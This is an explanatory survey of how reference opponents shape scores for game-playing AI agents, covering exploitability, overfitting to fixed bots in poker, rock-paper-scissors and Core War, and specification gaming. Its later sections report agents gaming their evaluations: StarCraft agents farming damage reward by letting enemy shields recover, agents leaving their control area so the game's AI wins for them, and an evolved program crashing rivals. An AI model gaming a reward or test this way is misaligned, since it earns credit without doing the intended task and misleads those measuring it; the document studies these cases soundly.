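# Human-written strategies as reference opponents in the evaluation of game-playing AI agents

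## Why an agent's score depends on its opponent

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses one player's moves in a game. Researchers have used such programs to measure progress in artificial intelligence since at least Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959. Tests of these programs usually produce a number, such as a score, win rate or rating. That number depends on the agent and the game, and in a two-player game it also depends on the opponent. For example, a chess program that beats every beginner may lose every game to a master, and neither result alone shows how good the program is.

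Because an agent's score depends on its opponent, benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare agents, usually fix the opponents in advance. These fixed opponents are called reference opponents. Many are programs whose rules a person wrote by hand, such as the computer players that ship with commercial games, old entries from programming competitions, and classic strategies from game theory. Researchers can compare two agents that have never played each other by their results against the same reference opponent, but a poorly chosen opponent makes the comparison less informative. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that match results give only a relative ranking, and that the order of that ranking can change with the mix of agents in the test.

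### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives, for everything the player might observe, the probability of choosing each available action. A person can write a policy as a list of if-then rules, and a learning algorithm can store one in a neural network.

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both score more if neither betrays than if both do.

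In game theory, a best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against an opponent whose policy is fixed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis on game-playing programs, describes a procedure for finding one by working backwards from the end of the game. On the agent's turns, the procedure chooses the action with the highest expected score, and on the opponent's turns, it averages over the opponent's known probabilities. It never has to randomise, so every fixed opponent has a best response that always plays the same action in a given situation. Such a policy may be entirely predictable to a different opponent, even though no policy scores higher against the original one.

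A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy comes with a guarantee. Write u(π, π′) for the average payoff to a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses π′. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over π of min over π′ of u(π, π′) = min over π′ of max over π of u(π, π′) = v*

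The left-hand expression is the most a player can secure against an opponent who always finds the best reply. The middle expression is the least the opponent can hold that player to. Both equal v*, the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy averages at least v* against any opponent, but may average no more than that even against one who makes many mistakes, because the policy is not designed to exploit them.

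Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. If b(π) is the opponent's best response to π, then

exploitability(π) = v* − u(π, b(π))

In a zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is the amount a best response to it gains beyond the value of the game. It is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for every other. Calculating it requires no reference opponent, because the best response is already the worst opponent the policy could face, so one might wonder why anybody tests agents in any other way.

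For most games of interest, researchers evaluate agents by playing matches rather than by measuring exploitability, which is how much an agent loses to the best possible response to its strategy. Computing that response exactly requires a pass through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, and out of reach for the no-limit form, which has about 10^160. Exploitability can also fail to separate strong agents from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time.

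In a cyclic game, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, so no single ranking predicts every match. Elo gives each player one number, fitted so that differences in rating predict win rates, and therefore cannot represent such a cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) describes rock-paper-scissors as fully cyclic, with a single Nash equilibrium, which is to play each action a third of the time.

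The problem can be worse in mixed-motive games, because different equilibria of the same game can give a player different payoffs. If two players each follow an equilibrium policy, but from different equilibria, both can do arbitrarily badly. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because defecting is the best reply to any move. Over many rounds with the same partner, however, the best policy depends on that partner. Constant defection scores highest against a partner who always cooperates, but it scores worse than steady cooperation against one who cooperates only until the first defection.

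### Who the opponents are, and when an agent meets them

The simplest reference opponent picks legal moves at random. A scripted bot follows rules that a person wrote. A search program looks ahead from the current position, usually with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and prefers the moves that did well in them. Its user can set its strength by changing the number of simulations, and *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) uses settings from 5 to 1,000. A trained agent has learned its policy from recorded games or from practice, often against copies or earlier versions of itself (self-play). A language model can also be an opponent if it receives a text description of the game.

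Agents can also be tested against people. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for the strategy game StarCraft II, suggests that a wide panel of human players, including professionals, would be perhaps the most informative test and also the hardest to carry out. In poker, for example, luck plays so large a part that matches between agents, or between agents and humans, had to run for weeks before the results were statistically meaningful, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026).

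The stage at which the agent meets the opponent matters just as much. During training, the agent learns from its games against the opponent, so the opponent directly shapes the policy. During tuning, the developer uses results against the opponent to choose settings or decide which saved version of the agent to keep. In the final test, games against the opponent produce the published score. The same program can be used at all three stages, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it was.

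In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) are unusually careful about their reference opponent, a rule-based expert they wrote for the card game gin rummy. They never trained an agent against the expert, but they used it both to choose which saved version of an agent to report and to grade that version. They graded the chosen version on 2,000 new games, and still warn that the figure carries "the optimism of a chosen maximum". New games should remove most of the luck in the choice, but they don't correct for a version that happens to suit the expert's particular habits.

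Other benchmarks divide their opponents between tuning and testing differently. Mathieu and colleagues tune against one of StarCraft II's built-in bots because it takes far fewer resources to play. They reserve six trained agents for the final test, which also includes the built-in bot. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), language models write and revise a game-playing program, which they can test against a frozen collection of competition entries. The models see the source code of only one entry and get a limited number of trial matches. But the published figure is the highest rating from any full trial, so the same opponents are used for both tuning and the test. A held-out opponent is one that appears only in the test. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) marks in its results which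 opponents the agent had trained against, so the held-out ones are easy to find.

### Why designers choose programs written by people

The first consideration in choosing an opponent is speed. According to figures from Kelidari and colleagues, the gin rummy expert plays 600 games in about two minutes. They also tried a language model as a live training opponent, but it was far too slow because a single run requires tens of thousands of moves from the opponent.

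Opponents that are easier to set up can make an agent look stronger than it is or provide no useful comparison. In one study, trained agents beat a random player more than 99% of the time and tied with copies of themselves, as almost any competent agent would be expected to do. An expert opponent beat these agents in 70 to 99% of games, a range wide enough to distinguish better training methods from worse ones. A reference opponent must be neither too weak nor too strong. *Evolving Evaluation Functions for Collectible Card Game AI* (2021) notes that win rates against a weak opponent soon approach their ceiling, while an agent may win no games against a very strong one, and in both cases the score stops reflecting improvement.

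Designers also want test results to be reproducible. *FM-Bench* (2026), a management game for language models, uses 15 hand-written rivals, on the reasoning that absolute scores are comparable only if the test stays the same. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) replaces the human player with three scripted bots for much the same reason. *CivBench* (2026), which tests language models against the built-in opponents of the game Civilization VI, fixes the map and the random seeds, but its results still depend on the version of the game. Bots can also repeat themselves so exactly that extra games add no evidence. In the real-time strategy tests of *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, 20 of the 36 pairings of a bot with itself ended in four identical draws.

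A person can also read and change a hand-written program, whereas it would be much harder to isolate one behavior in a neural network and switch it off. In gin rummy, a player may end the hand early by "knocking" or hold out for a perfect hand, called gin, which scores more. Kelidari and colleagues wrote their expert to knock as soon as the rules allow. Because this was an assumption, they changed only that part of the program so that the expert waited for gin, and its win rate against their best self-play agent fell from 70% to 15%.

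Finally, scripts can stay useful as opponents long after they are written. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) tested modern learning methods against bots that programmers had submitted to contests more than twenty years earlier. None of the methods outperformed the best two bots.

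All of these advantages, and the main objection, come from the opponent's strategy being fixed. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that developers who know the standard opponents can specialise their systems to them. *FM-Bench* acknowledges that its scripts do not model rivals who adapt.

### A bot that favours scissors

R226BOT, one of the bots in Lanctot and colleagues' collection, plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%, regardless of what its opponent does. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

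Suppose a rock-paper-scissors bot plays scissors in 60% of rounds and rock and paper in 20% each, and a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against this bot, an agent that always plays rock averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round. An agent that always plays paper wins 20% of rounds and loses 60%, so it averages −0.4. One that always plays scissors wins as often as it loses and averages 0. Always playing rock is the best response, because no mixture of the three actions can score higher than the best of them. An agent that plays each action a third of the time averages 0 whatever the bot does, because it wins, loses and ties equally often.

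The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so an agent's exploitability is its average loss per round to a perfect opponent. Against an agent that always plays rock, that opponent plays paper and wins every round.

| Policy | Average score per round against the bot | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.4 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Always scissors | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | −0.4 | 1 |

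A test that used only this bot would rank always-rock first, although anyone who noticed the habit could win every round against it. The same test would give equal scores to the one policy in the table that nobody can exploit and a policy that loses every round to rock. Mixing rock with uniform play is safer than always playing rock, but it earns less against the bot. An agent that plays rock in a fraction q of rounds and plays uniformly in the others earns 0.4q against the bot and can lose q to a perfect opponent.

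The uniform player is not necessarily the better one. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, the newsgroup thread explaining the rules of his contest, Billings (1999) barred the uniform player and told entrants that they should not want to enter it, because it cannot exploit weaker programs and so was bound to finish in the middle. He distinguished "optimal" play, which risks nothing, from "maximal" play, which accepts some risk to profit from an opponent's weaknesses. The contest was about maximal play, and Billings had entrants face a standard set of "dummy bots" as well as each other. By the standard of maximal play, always-rock was the right strategy against this bot.

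Always-rock beats this bot without detecting its surplus of scissors. A program that detected the surplus and switched to rock would get nearly the same score, even though the contest was meant to reveal which programs can adapt in this way. The two programs' scores differ more against other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues found that always-rock lost about 610 points per 1,000-round match on average against the full collection of 43 bots, while the uniform player broke even.

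People disagreed from the start about how much the choice of opponents matters in general. Randolph Jones, a participant in the thread, argued that any program that departs from randomness will do well against some opponents and badly against others, so the winner would be whoever drew a lucky field. Billings replied that the strongest programs were objectively stronger and that the exact make-up of the field would have little effect on the result. Jones is plainly right about a policy as rigid as always-rock, but the answer is less clear for programs that adapt to their opponents, and we can't settle it by calculating one bot's scores.

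An agent can also score highly by doing something the designer never meant to reward, which is called specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that the developers or users did not intend but that scores highly under the evaluation. (Some writers call it reward hacking, though others reserve that term for what happens during training.) For example, before the 1999 contest began, Tim Dierks submitted a program that reverse-engineered the random number generator and so won every round against the uniform player, which no legitimate strategy can beat on average. Billings congratulated him and kept the program out of the official event.

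Always-rock scored 0.4 without breaking a rule or touching a random number generator. Whether that is an achievement or an accident of the test depends on what the designer wanted to find out, and the score is the same either way. A result against a reference opponent therefore doesn't establish how strong the agent is against players outside the test, or whether the test measures the intended ability.

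## What happens when an agent is optimised against one fixed opponent

Anyone can see that rock is the best reply to a bot that favours scissors. In larger games nobody can find the best reply by inspection, but a learning algorithm can approach it by playing many games against the same opponent. The main argument against testing with one fixed opponent concerns what such an algorithm produces. It has four steps:

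1. An opponent whose policy never changes is, for the agent, part of the environment, so the game becomes a decision problem for one player.
2. Optimising the agent in that problem moves it towards a best response to the opponent.
3. A best response to a flawed opponent can itself be easy to beat.
4. A high score against the opponent therefore need not mean that the agent is strong against anyone else.

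The argument applies to any fixed opponent, whoever wrote it. Some of the best evidence comes from opponents that an algorithm computed, or from language models, but it is also relevant to scripted bots, which are fixed too.

### Folding the opponent into the environment

Suppose that in state s of a game the agent chooses action a and the opponent chooses action o. The game then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, o) and pays the agent R(s, a, o) on average. If the opponent always chooses o with the same probability β(o | s), the agent can average over the opponent's choices:

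T_β(s′ | s, a) = Σ_o β(o | s) · T(s′ | s, a, o)

R_β(s, a) = Σ_o β(o | s) · R(s, a, o)

These two functions define a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single player who acts in an uncertain world. The opponent is represented only by fixed numbers in the functions. For the bot that favours scissors, there is only one state, and R_β(rock) is the familiar 0.4 a round. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the agent can therefore ignore the opponent's presence and use ordinary single-agent learning, but that opponents with fixed policies are often unrealistic.

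The reduction also covers bots that react to the agent, as long as the state includes whatever they react to. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) studies repeated games in which the opponent's next move depends on a limited number of past rounds, and uses those rounds as the state. For example, a rock-paper-scissors bot might always play the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. The state is then the agent's last move, and an agent that repeats rock, scissors, paper in that order wins every round after the first.

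A bot that secretly picks one of several scripts at the start of a match also counts as a fixed opponent. The agent cannot see which script it faces, but *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out that an agent with a perfect memory can use everything it has observed so far as the state. The reduction to a single-agent problem fails when the opponent's rule itself changes from match to match, as a human player's does.

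*Adversarial Policies* (2019) uses the same reduction to attack trained agents. The attacker holds the victim's policy fixed, treats it as part of the environment and trains a policy to beat it. Training an agent against a reference opponent is therefore mathematically the same task as attacking that opponent. Because the attacker cannot inspect the victim's policy, it doesn't know T_β even if it knows the rules of the game, so it has to learn by playing.

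### How quickly training finds a weakness

Training against β increases u(π, β), the agent's average payoff against β, and so moves the agent towards a best response. This payoff doesn't depend on any other opponent, so training does not penalise a habit that is harmless against β, however much it would lower the agent's payoff against others.

An agent can reach a perfect score against one fixed opponent with very little optimisation. GnuGo, a well-known Go program, makes some of its choices at random. *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI* (St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues, 2016) made 32 predictable variants of it by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates those choices. A simple algorithm then picked one variant for each game on a small board, favouring those that had won before. Against any single fixed variant, it was winning every game within 128 games as Black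 and within 32 as White. Two variants with fixed seeds play exactly the same game every time they meet, so the algorithm had found a winning game and replayed it, without improving how GnuGo plays Go.

Language models take longer to learn to beat a fixed opponent, and the result is harder to interpret. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, mainly to see whether the games would improve their reasoning. It compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents, which were a random player and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Performance collapsed in training against the random player. Training against Gemini worked at first, and the win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. However, gains on the wider set of games and reasoning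 tests levelled off below those from self-play.

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini rather than continuing to learn. The win rate alone can't establish this, because a model that was improving at the games in general would also beat Gemini more often. Better evidence is that the model's results on other tests levelled off. Throughout training, the self-play model won 51 to 52% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, even though its results elsewhere kept improving. Under either method, the win rate against the training opponent is a poor guide to general progress.

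### Best responses that lose to nearly everyone

A policy that beats one opponent by a wide margin may still lose to others. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested this in two-player limit Texas hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Computers of the time could not calculate an exact best response, so the researchers approximated it. They recorded a poker program over several million hands, usually five million, and counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation. They then computed the best response to those frequencies in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. They did this for seven programs and played each response against all seven and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium.

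Results are given in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750. The best response to A60, a program from a failed earlier experiment, won 2,170 against A60, the highest score in the study. It lost to all seven other players, by between 305 and 701. The loss of 701, almost as large as if it had folded every hand, was to A80, another failed experiment. A80 was a very weak program, and its own best response won 1,048 against it. A60 itself beat the best responses to all six of the other programs.

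A best response to one fixed opponent doesn't need defences against tactics that opponent never uses. If a poker bot never bluffs, for example, the best reply to its bets is to fold every middling hand. An agent that has learned to do this will repeatedly give up pots to a player who bets with any hand.

Closely related programs did share weaknesses. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1399 also beat S1239, by 75 a hand, but the response computed for S1239 won 106. Even a small difference between the training and test opponents reduced winnings by about 30%.

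A stronger reference opponent does not solve the problem, because even a perfect opponent only limits the agent's score and doesn't force the agent to become hard to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores 0 on average against a player who chooses uniformly at random, so every policy is a best response to that player, including always playing rock.

### Specialists and generalists in Core War

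A more recent experiment used opponents that people had written by hand. Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior's process ends if it runs a certain kind of instruction, so warriors are designed to place that instruction where their rivals will run it. Hobbyists have written many warriors, whose strategies include copying themselves across memory and scanning it for enemies.

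In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise new warriors. They ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. At each step the model modified an existing warrior, and the search kept the result if it did better against the target than the best warrior of the same type so far. A warrior's type depended on how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it used. Keeping the best of each type stopped the search from settling too early on one design.

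The score rewarded both survival and attack. At every moment of a battle, the warriors still alive shared a fixed amount of credit, so eliminating a rival increased each survivor's share. One warrior defeated another if it collected more credit on average in one-on-one battles from 20 random starting positions.

Of the 294 human-written warriors, 283 lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% of the 294. The first figure counts every opponent that any evolved warrior beat or tied, and the collection includes a specialist for each opponent. No single player could achieve it without knowing in advance which opponent it would face.

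The 27.9% is still an improvement. Warriors that the model wrote without any search defeated an average of 1.7% of the human-written ones. That figure leaves out ties, but ties are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Optimising against one opponent seems to have produced some general skill, along with much that worked only against that opponent.

Kumar and colleagues then added each round's champion to the opposition. Starting from one human-written warrior, they evolved a second to beat it, a third to beat both, and so on. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written ones. The average share that a champion defeated or tied rose over the rounds. One warrior they chose as an example defeated 80% of the human-written programs. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the work, presents this as a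 way to get more robust programs without optimising directly on a large set of human-written ones.

The share also rose when each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so changing the opponent helped even without keeping older champions. Keeping ten past champions as opponents instead of one also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the warriors by 77%.

Each round's search began with all the earlier champions, so later warriors were the product of more search as well as more varied opposition. Comparing early and late rounds does not separate the two effects.

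### From weak bots to tree search

*PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of tabletop games for training agents, reports a similar failure in a much simpler game. In an earlier version of the work, the team had trained agents against a random player or against a bot that tries every legal action and takes the one with the best immediate result. At tic-tac-toe, the agents won 96% of games against the random player and 100% against the bot. The paper reports that their policies did not transfer to games against Monte Carlo tree search, but gives no win rate.

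Midway through training, an agent trained by self-play won about 20% of its tic-tac-toe games against tree search and lost most of the others. By the end, it won only about 5% but tied about 90%, which is close to the best possible result against sound play. A benchmark that counted only wins would have ranked the earlier, much weaker version higher.

Self-play did not raise scores in every game. In the two-player card games Love Letter and Exploding Kittens, agents trained against the look-ahead bot beat it in 52% and 77% of games, while agents trained by self-play beat it in 22% and 49%. Balla and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because only one group had trained against the test opponent. For the same reason, the gap gives a rough idea of how much such training can raise a score.

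### Where the argument is weaker

The argument says that a high score need not mean general strength, which leaves open how often it does. One favourable case is a game with a strict ranking. Suppose every policy had a single strength f, and the payoff was the difference between the two players' strengths:

u(π, β) = f(π) − f(β)

For a fixed opponent, f(β) is constant, so the policy that maximises u(π, β) is the one with the highest f. Even the best response to the worst bot would therefore be the best player in the game. Real games rarely have this structure, but the closer a game comes to it, the safer it is to generalise from one opponent.

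An agent's win rate against a weak bot soon reaches its ceiling, and an agent that wins every training game gets no signal from the results about how to improve.

Randomised opponents are harder to exploit, because the agent cannot win by replaying one game. When St-Pierre and colleagues chose the best seeds against the original programs, which still picked their own seeds at random, the win rate was 62% in Go and 53.5% in chess, rather than 100%. The chosen seeds were still specialised, and an opponent allowed to pick its seed in response beat them easily. A mixture of seeds designed as an equilibrium did slightly worse against the original programs but much better against that opponent. An opponent that plays randomly can also still be exploited if it has a steady bias. For example, always playing rock wins more often than it loses against the random bot that favours scissors.

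The optimisation may also be too weak to reach a best response. In the board game Stratego, *PyTAG*'s earlier agents won only 2% of games against the look-ahead bot after training against it, while the self-play agent won 95%. Other details of the training may have differed, but the earlier agents clearly had not overfitted to the bot. A modest amount of training probably teaches mostly skills that help against any opponent, such as avoiding immediate losses, before it teaches tricks that work only against one. The early gains and later plateau in *SPIRAL* fit that pattern, though they don't prove it.

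Finally, the agent may never have trained against the reference opponent. Training has then not pushed it towards a best response to that opponent, so its score is a fair sample of one pairing. CFR5, for example, beat all seven of the other poker programs, though it was not a response to any of them. But a developer can overfit without any learning algorithm. St-Pierre and colleagues describe a developer who builds a program by trial and error, accepting any change that raises its win rate against program X. The result may do very well against X and badly against program Y. *AlphaStar Unplugged* chooses settings by their results against a built-in StarCraft II bot, which creates a milder pressure to overfit.

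### Trading winnings for safety

A fixed opponent can also make a strong agent look weak, because an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit mistakes. CFR5 won only 93 a hand from A60, while the best response won 2,170. In a test that used A60 alone, CFR5 would score about 4% as much as the best response, even though CFR5 won 620 a hand when the two played each other.

Johanson and colleagues looked for policies between these extremes. Their method, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows a known policy β in a fraction p of hands and may play anything in the rest. The agent then uses an equilibrium policy for this modified game. In the unrestricted hands, a perfect opponent holds the agent to the value of the game minus the agent's exploitability. The agent therefore maximises

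p · u(π, β) + (1 − p) · (v* − exploitability(π))

With p = 0 this gives an equilibrium policy of the original game, and with p = 1 it gives a best response to β. For any p above zero, no policy that is at least as safe can score higher against β, because such a policy would have a higher value in the formula and the agent would use it instead.

The scissors-heavy bot gives a small example. The weakness of always-rock is paper, which scissors beats, so mixing in some scissors gives protection where the agent most needs it. Working through the formula gives three policies, depending on p:

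| Weight p on the bot | Policy | Score per round against the bot | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/9 and 5/6 | Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 5/6 | Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two thirds of the winnings at one third of the risk. It also earns more than mixing rock with uniform play, which would earn 0.13 at the same risk.

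Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker, where giving up a little profit against the known opponent greatly reduced exploitability. They chose p separately for each of the seven programs to give each response an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the one each response was built to beat.

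| Built to beat | Best response: against that program | Best response: average | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

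The restricted responses won much less than the best responses against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, but about as much against the three S programs. The restricted response did slightly better against S1239, which is possible because the best responses were approximations. CFR5 averaged 56, so the restricted responses were about as good as an equilibrium player against all the opponents taken together, and clearly better against their targets.

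Johanson and colleagues also tested the responses against opponents they were not designed to beat. They gave an adaptive player four restricted responses, and it chose among them based on their results during matches of 1,000 hands. This player won more than CFR5 against two competition programs from other developers. The same player did poorly when it was given four pure best responses instead. Knowledge of one opponent's weaknesses helped against unfamiliar opponents only when the policy also limited how much it could lose.

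Some developers deliberately accept that their agent will be easier to exploit so that it can win more against weak opponents. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated the exploitability of several entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A perfect opponent could win 399 thousandths of a big blind per game from PULPO, which was designed with this trade-off, but only 135 and 141 from the two safest entrants. PULPO won the bankroll event, in which programs tried to win as much as possible from the rest of the field.

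PULPO's win was a fair result for a contest about taking money from that year's entrants, but it would poorly predict how PULPO would do against someone who had studied it. Exploitability, on the other hand, can make an agent look weaker than it would be in practice, because it assumes an opponent who knows the complete policy in advance. An ordinary rival would be unlikely to win close to 399 a game from PULPO.

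## Specification gaming in games with a scripted opponent

PULPO won its poker contest by playing in the way the organisers wanted to reward. Other agents have scored highly by crashing their opponents' programs, by dragging out battles they could have ended sooner, or by meeting teammates who lost to them on purpose. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended, and they often leave that unwritten. It is easier to begin with two questions about the behaviour itself:

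1. Do the rules allow it?
2. Would it still pay against a competent opponent, meaning one that plays soundly and whose program has no faults?

If the rules forbid the behaviour, the organisers can throw out the result. If the behaviour is legal but works only against a flawed opponent, the result stands, but the agent is unlikely to repeat it against a better one.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | Within the rules? | Pays against a competent opponent? |
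|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a strategic weakness | A program overwrites memory in the pattern that finds long rivals fastest | Yes | Less, if the opponent's program is short |
| Triggering a fault in the opponent's program | A five-in-a-row player moves so far away that its rivals run out of memory | Yes, on an infinite board | No |
| Farming a badly set reward | StarCraft agents let enemies recover, then damage them again | Yes | Only if the agents can afford a longer battle |
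| Interfering with the game or its scorer | StarCraft agents leave the area where they have control, and the game's own AI fights for them | No rule covered it | Only as far as the game's AI can win |
| Collusion between entrants | Prisoner's dilemma programs recognise a teammate and let it exploit them | Yes, in the 2004 contest | Yes, while teammates are in the field |

### Weak strategies and faulty programs

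Programmers who enter the same contest often share habits, and a search algorithm can find those habits. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) used evolution, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps those that do well, to write entries, called survivors, for a contest much like Core War. The programs share a memory that can be pictured as a grid with 256 bytes in each row. Human-written survivors usually write along the rows, but some evolved survivors wrote down the columns, hitting one byte in every 256. Most human entrants use the longest program the rules allow, which fills at least one whole row, so a single pass down any column always hits it.

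The advantage depends on the length of the rival program. A program that fitted into 64 consecutive bytes at a random position would have a 75% chance of escaping the first pass. Programmers could therefore protect themselves by writing shorter code, if they could spare the extra instructions. Exploiting such a weakness is ordinary strategy, and a human programmer who noticed the same pattern would deserve credit for it.

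*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered from researchers, describes a program that won at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play the game on an infinitely large board. Most submitted programs that searched ahead for good moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by evolution. Its method of encoding coordinates let it choose squares extremely far away, and it evolved to play such a move immediately, which won many games. The other programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

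The move was legal because an infinite board has no out-of-bounds squares, but it would waste a turn against a program that stored only the occupied squares. The wins are not evidence of skill at five-in-a-row, and a player who copied the opening against a person would start the game a move behind. One could still defend the result, because a contest between programs also tests whether they can handle every legal input.

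### Rewards that grow while the battle lasts

An agent can also do badly at the intended task without exploiting any mistake by its opponent. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a 2019 benchmark, stages small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the enemy units are scripted. Agents rarely win early in training, so a reward only for winning may give them little to learn from. SMAC therefore also rewards damage to enemy units, measured as lost health or shield points.

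Some enemies in SMAC are Protoss units, whose shields recover if nobody hits them for a while. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's designers, of how agents exploited this. When they had a chance to eliminate a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shields recover and then damaged it again, which earned more reward than finishing the battle. A later patch closed the loophole.

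Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, found a similar exploit in their own lightweight version of the benchmark. The formula for the reward makes it easy to see why it paid. Let D be the total damage the agents deal, k the number of enemies they kill, and w equal 1 if they win and 0 if they don't. Let H be the enemies' total health and shields at the start and n their number. The agents' total reward for a battle, called the return, is

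return = 20 · (D + 10k + 200w) / (H + 10n + 200)

If the agents kill every enemy and none recovers, then D = H, k = n and w = 1, so the return is exactly 20, the intended maximum. If the enemies recover R points during the battle and the agents remove those points too, the return becomes

20 + 20R / (H + 10n + 200)

The formula has no penalty for letting an enemy recover, and 100 points of repeated damage are worth half the victory bonus.

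In one scenario, each side has soldiers and a flying healer. A player who only wanted to win would usually have good reason to kill the enemy healer early. The agents killed it last, and they stopped shooting at damaged soldiers so that it could heal them. Their mean return was 24.63. If the agents won every battle, the repeated damage was about 23% of the denominator in the formula. If they lost some, the percentage must have been higher in the battles they won.

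A return above 20 is a warning that something is wrong with the reward, but it doesn't prove that the agents were farming it. In another scenario, agents that formed a line to avoid being surrounded averaged 20.25, presumably because some enemies healed a little on their own. Michalski and colleagues discovered the healer trick by watching the agents play.

SMAC and SMAClite treat healing differently. Michalski and colleagues read SMAC's code as subtracting an enemy's new health from its old health, so the agents lose reward whenever an enemy heals. If an enemy heals 50 points and the agents then remove them, the net reward is zero. They think the designers did not intend this and that it may confuse the agents during training. The best three algorithms barely reached 17.5 in SMAC's version of the scenario but came close to 25 in SMAClite. The difference of more than 7 points is therefore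 poor evidence that the agents fought better in SMAClite.

The SMAClite agents also did much worse when Michalski and colleagues put them into SMAC without further training. In the scenario with the healer, their return fell from 24.63 to 6.70. The exploit may have contributed, but return also fell from 20 to 8.96 for agents in a scenario with no healer. Other differences between the simulators, such as attack animations, could explain much of the drop.

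Farming requires an opponent weak enough to keep alive safely. It would be riskier against a stronger one, because every point an enemy recovers lets it fight for longer, and an agent that loses the battle also loses the victory bonus. A benchmark that reported only win rate would not reveal this behaviour, because an agent that kills the healer last still wins.

### Letting the game play itself

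Removing the reward for damage does not remove every exploit. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on SMAC, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without that reward. The agents' results were improving, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the games. The agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over the units and won battles for the agents.

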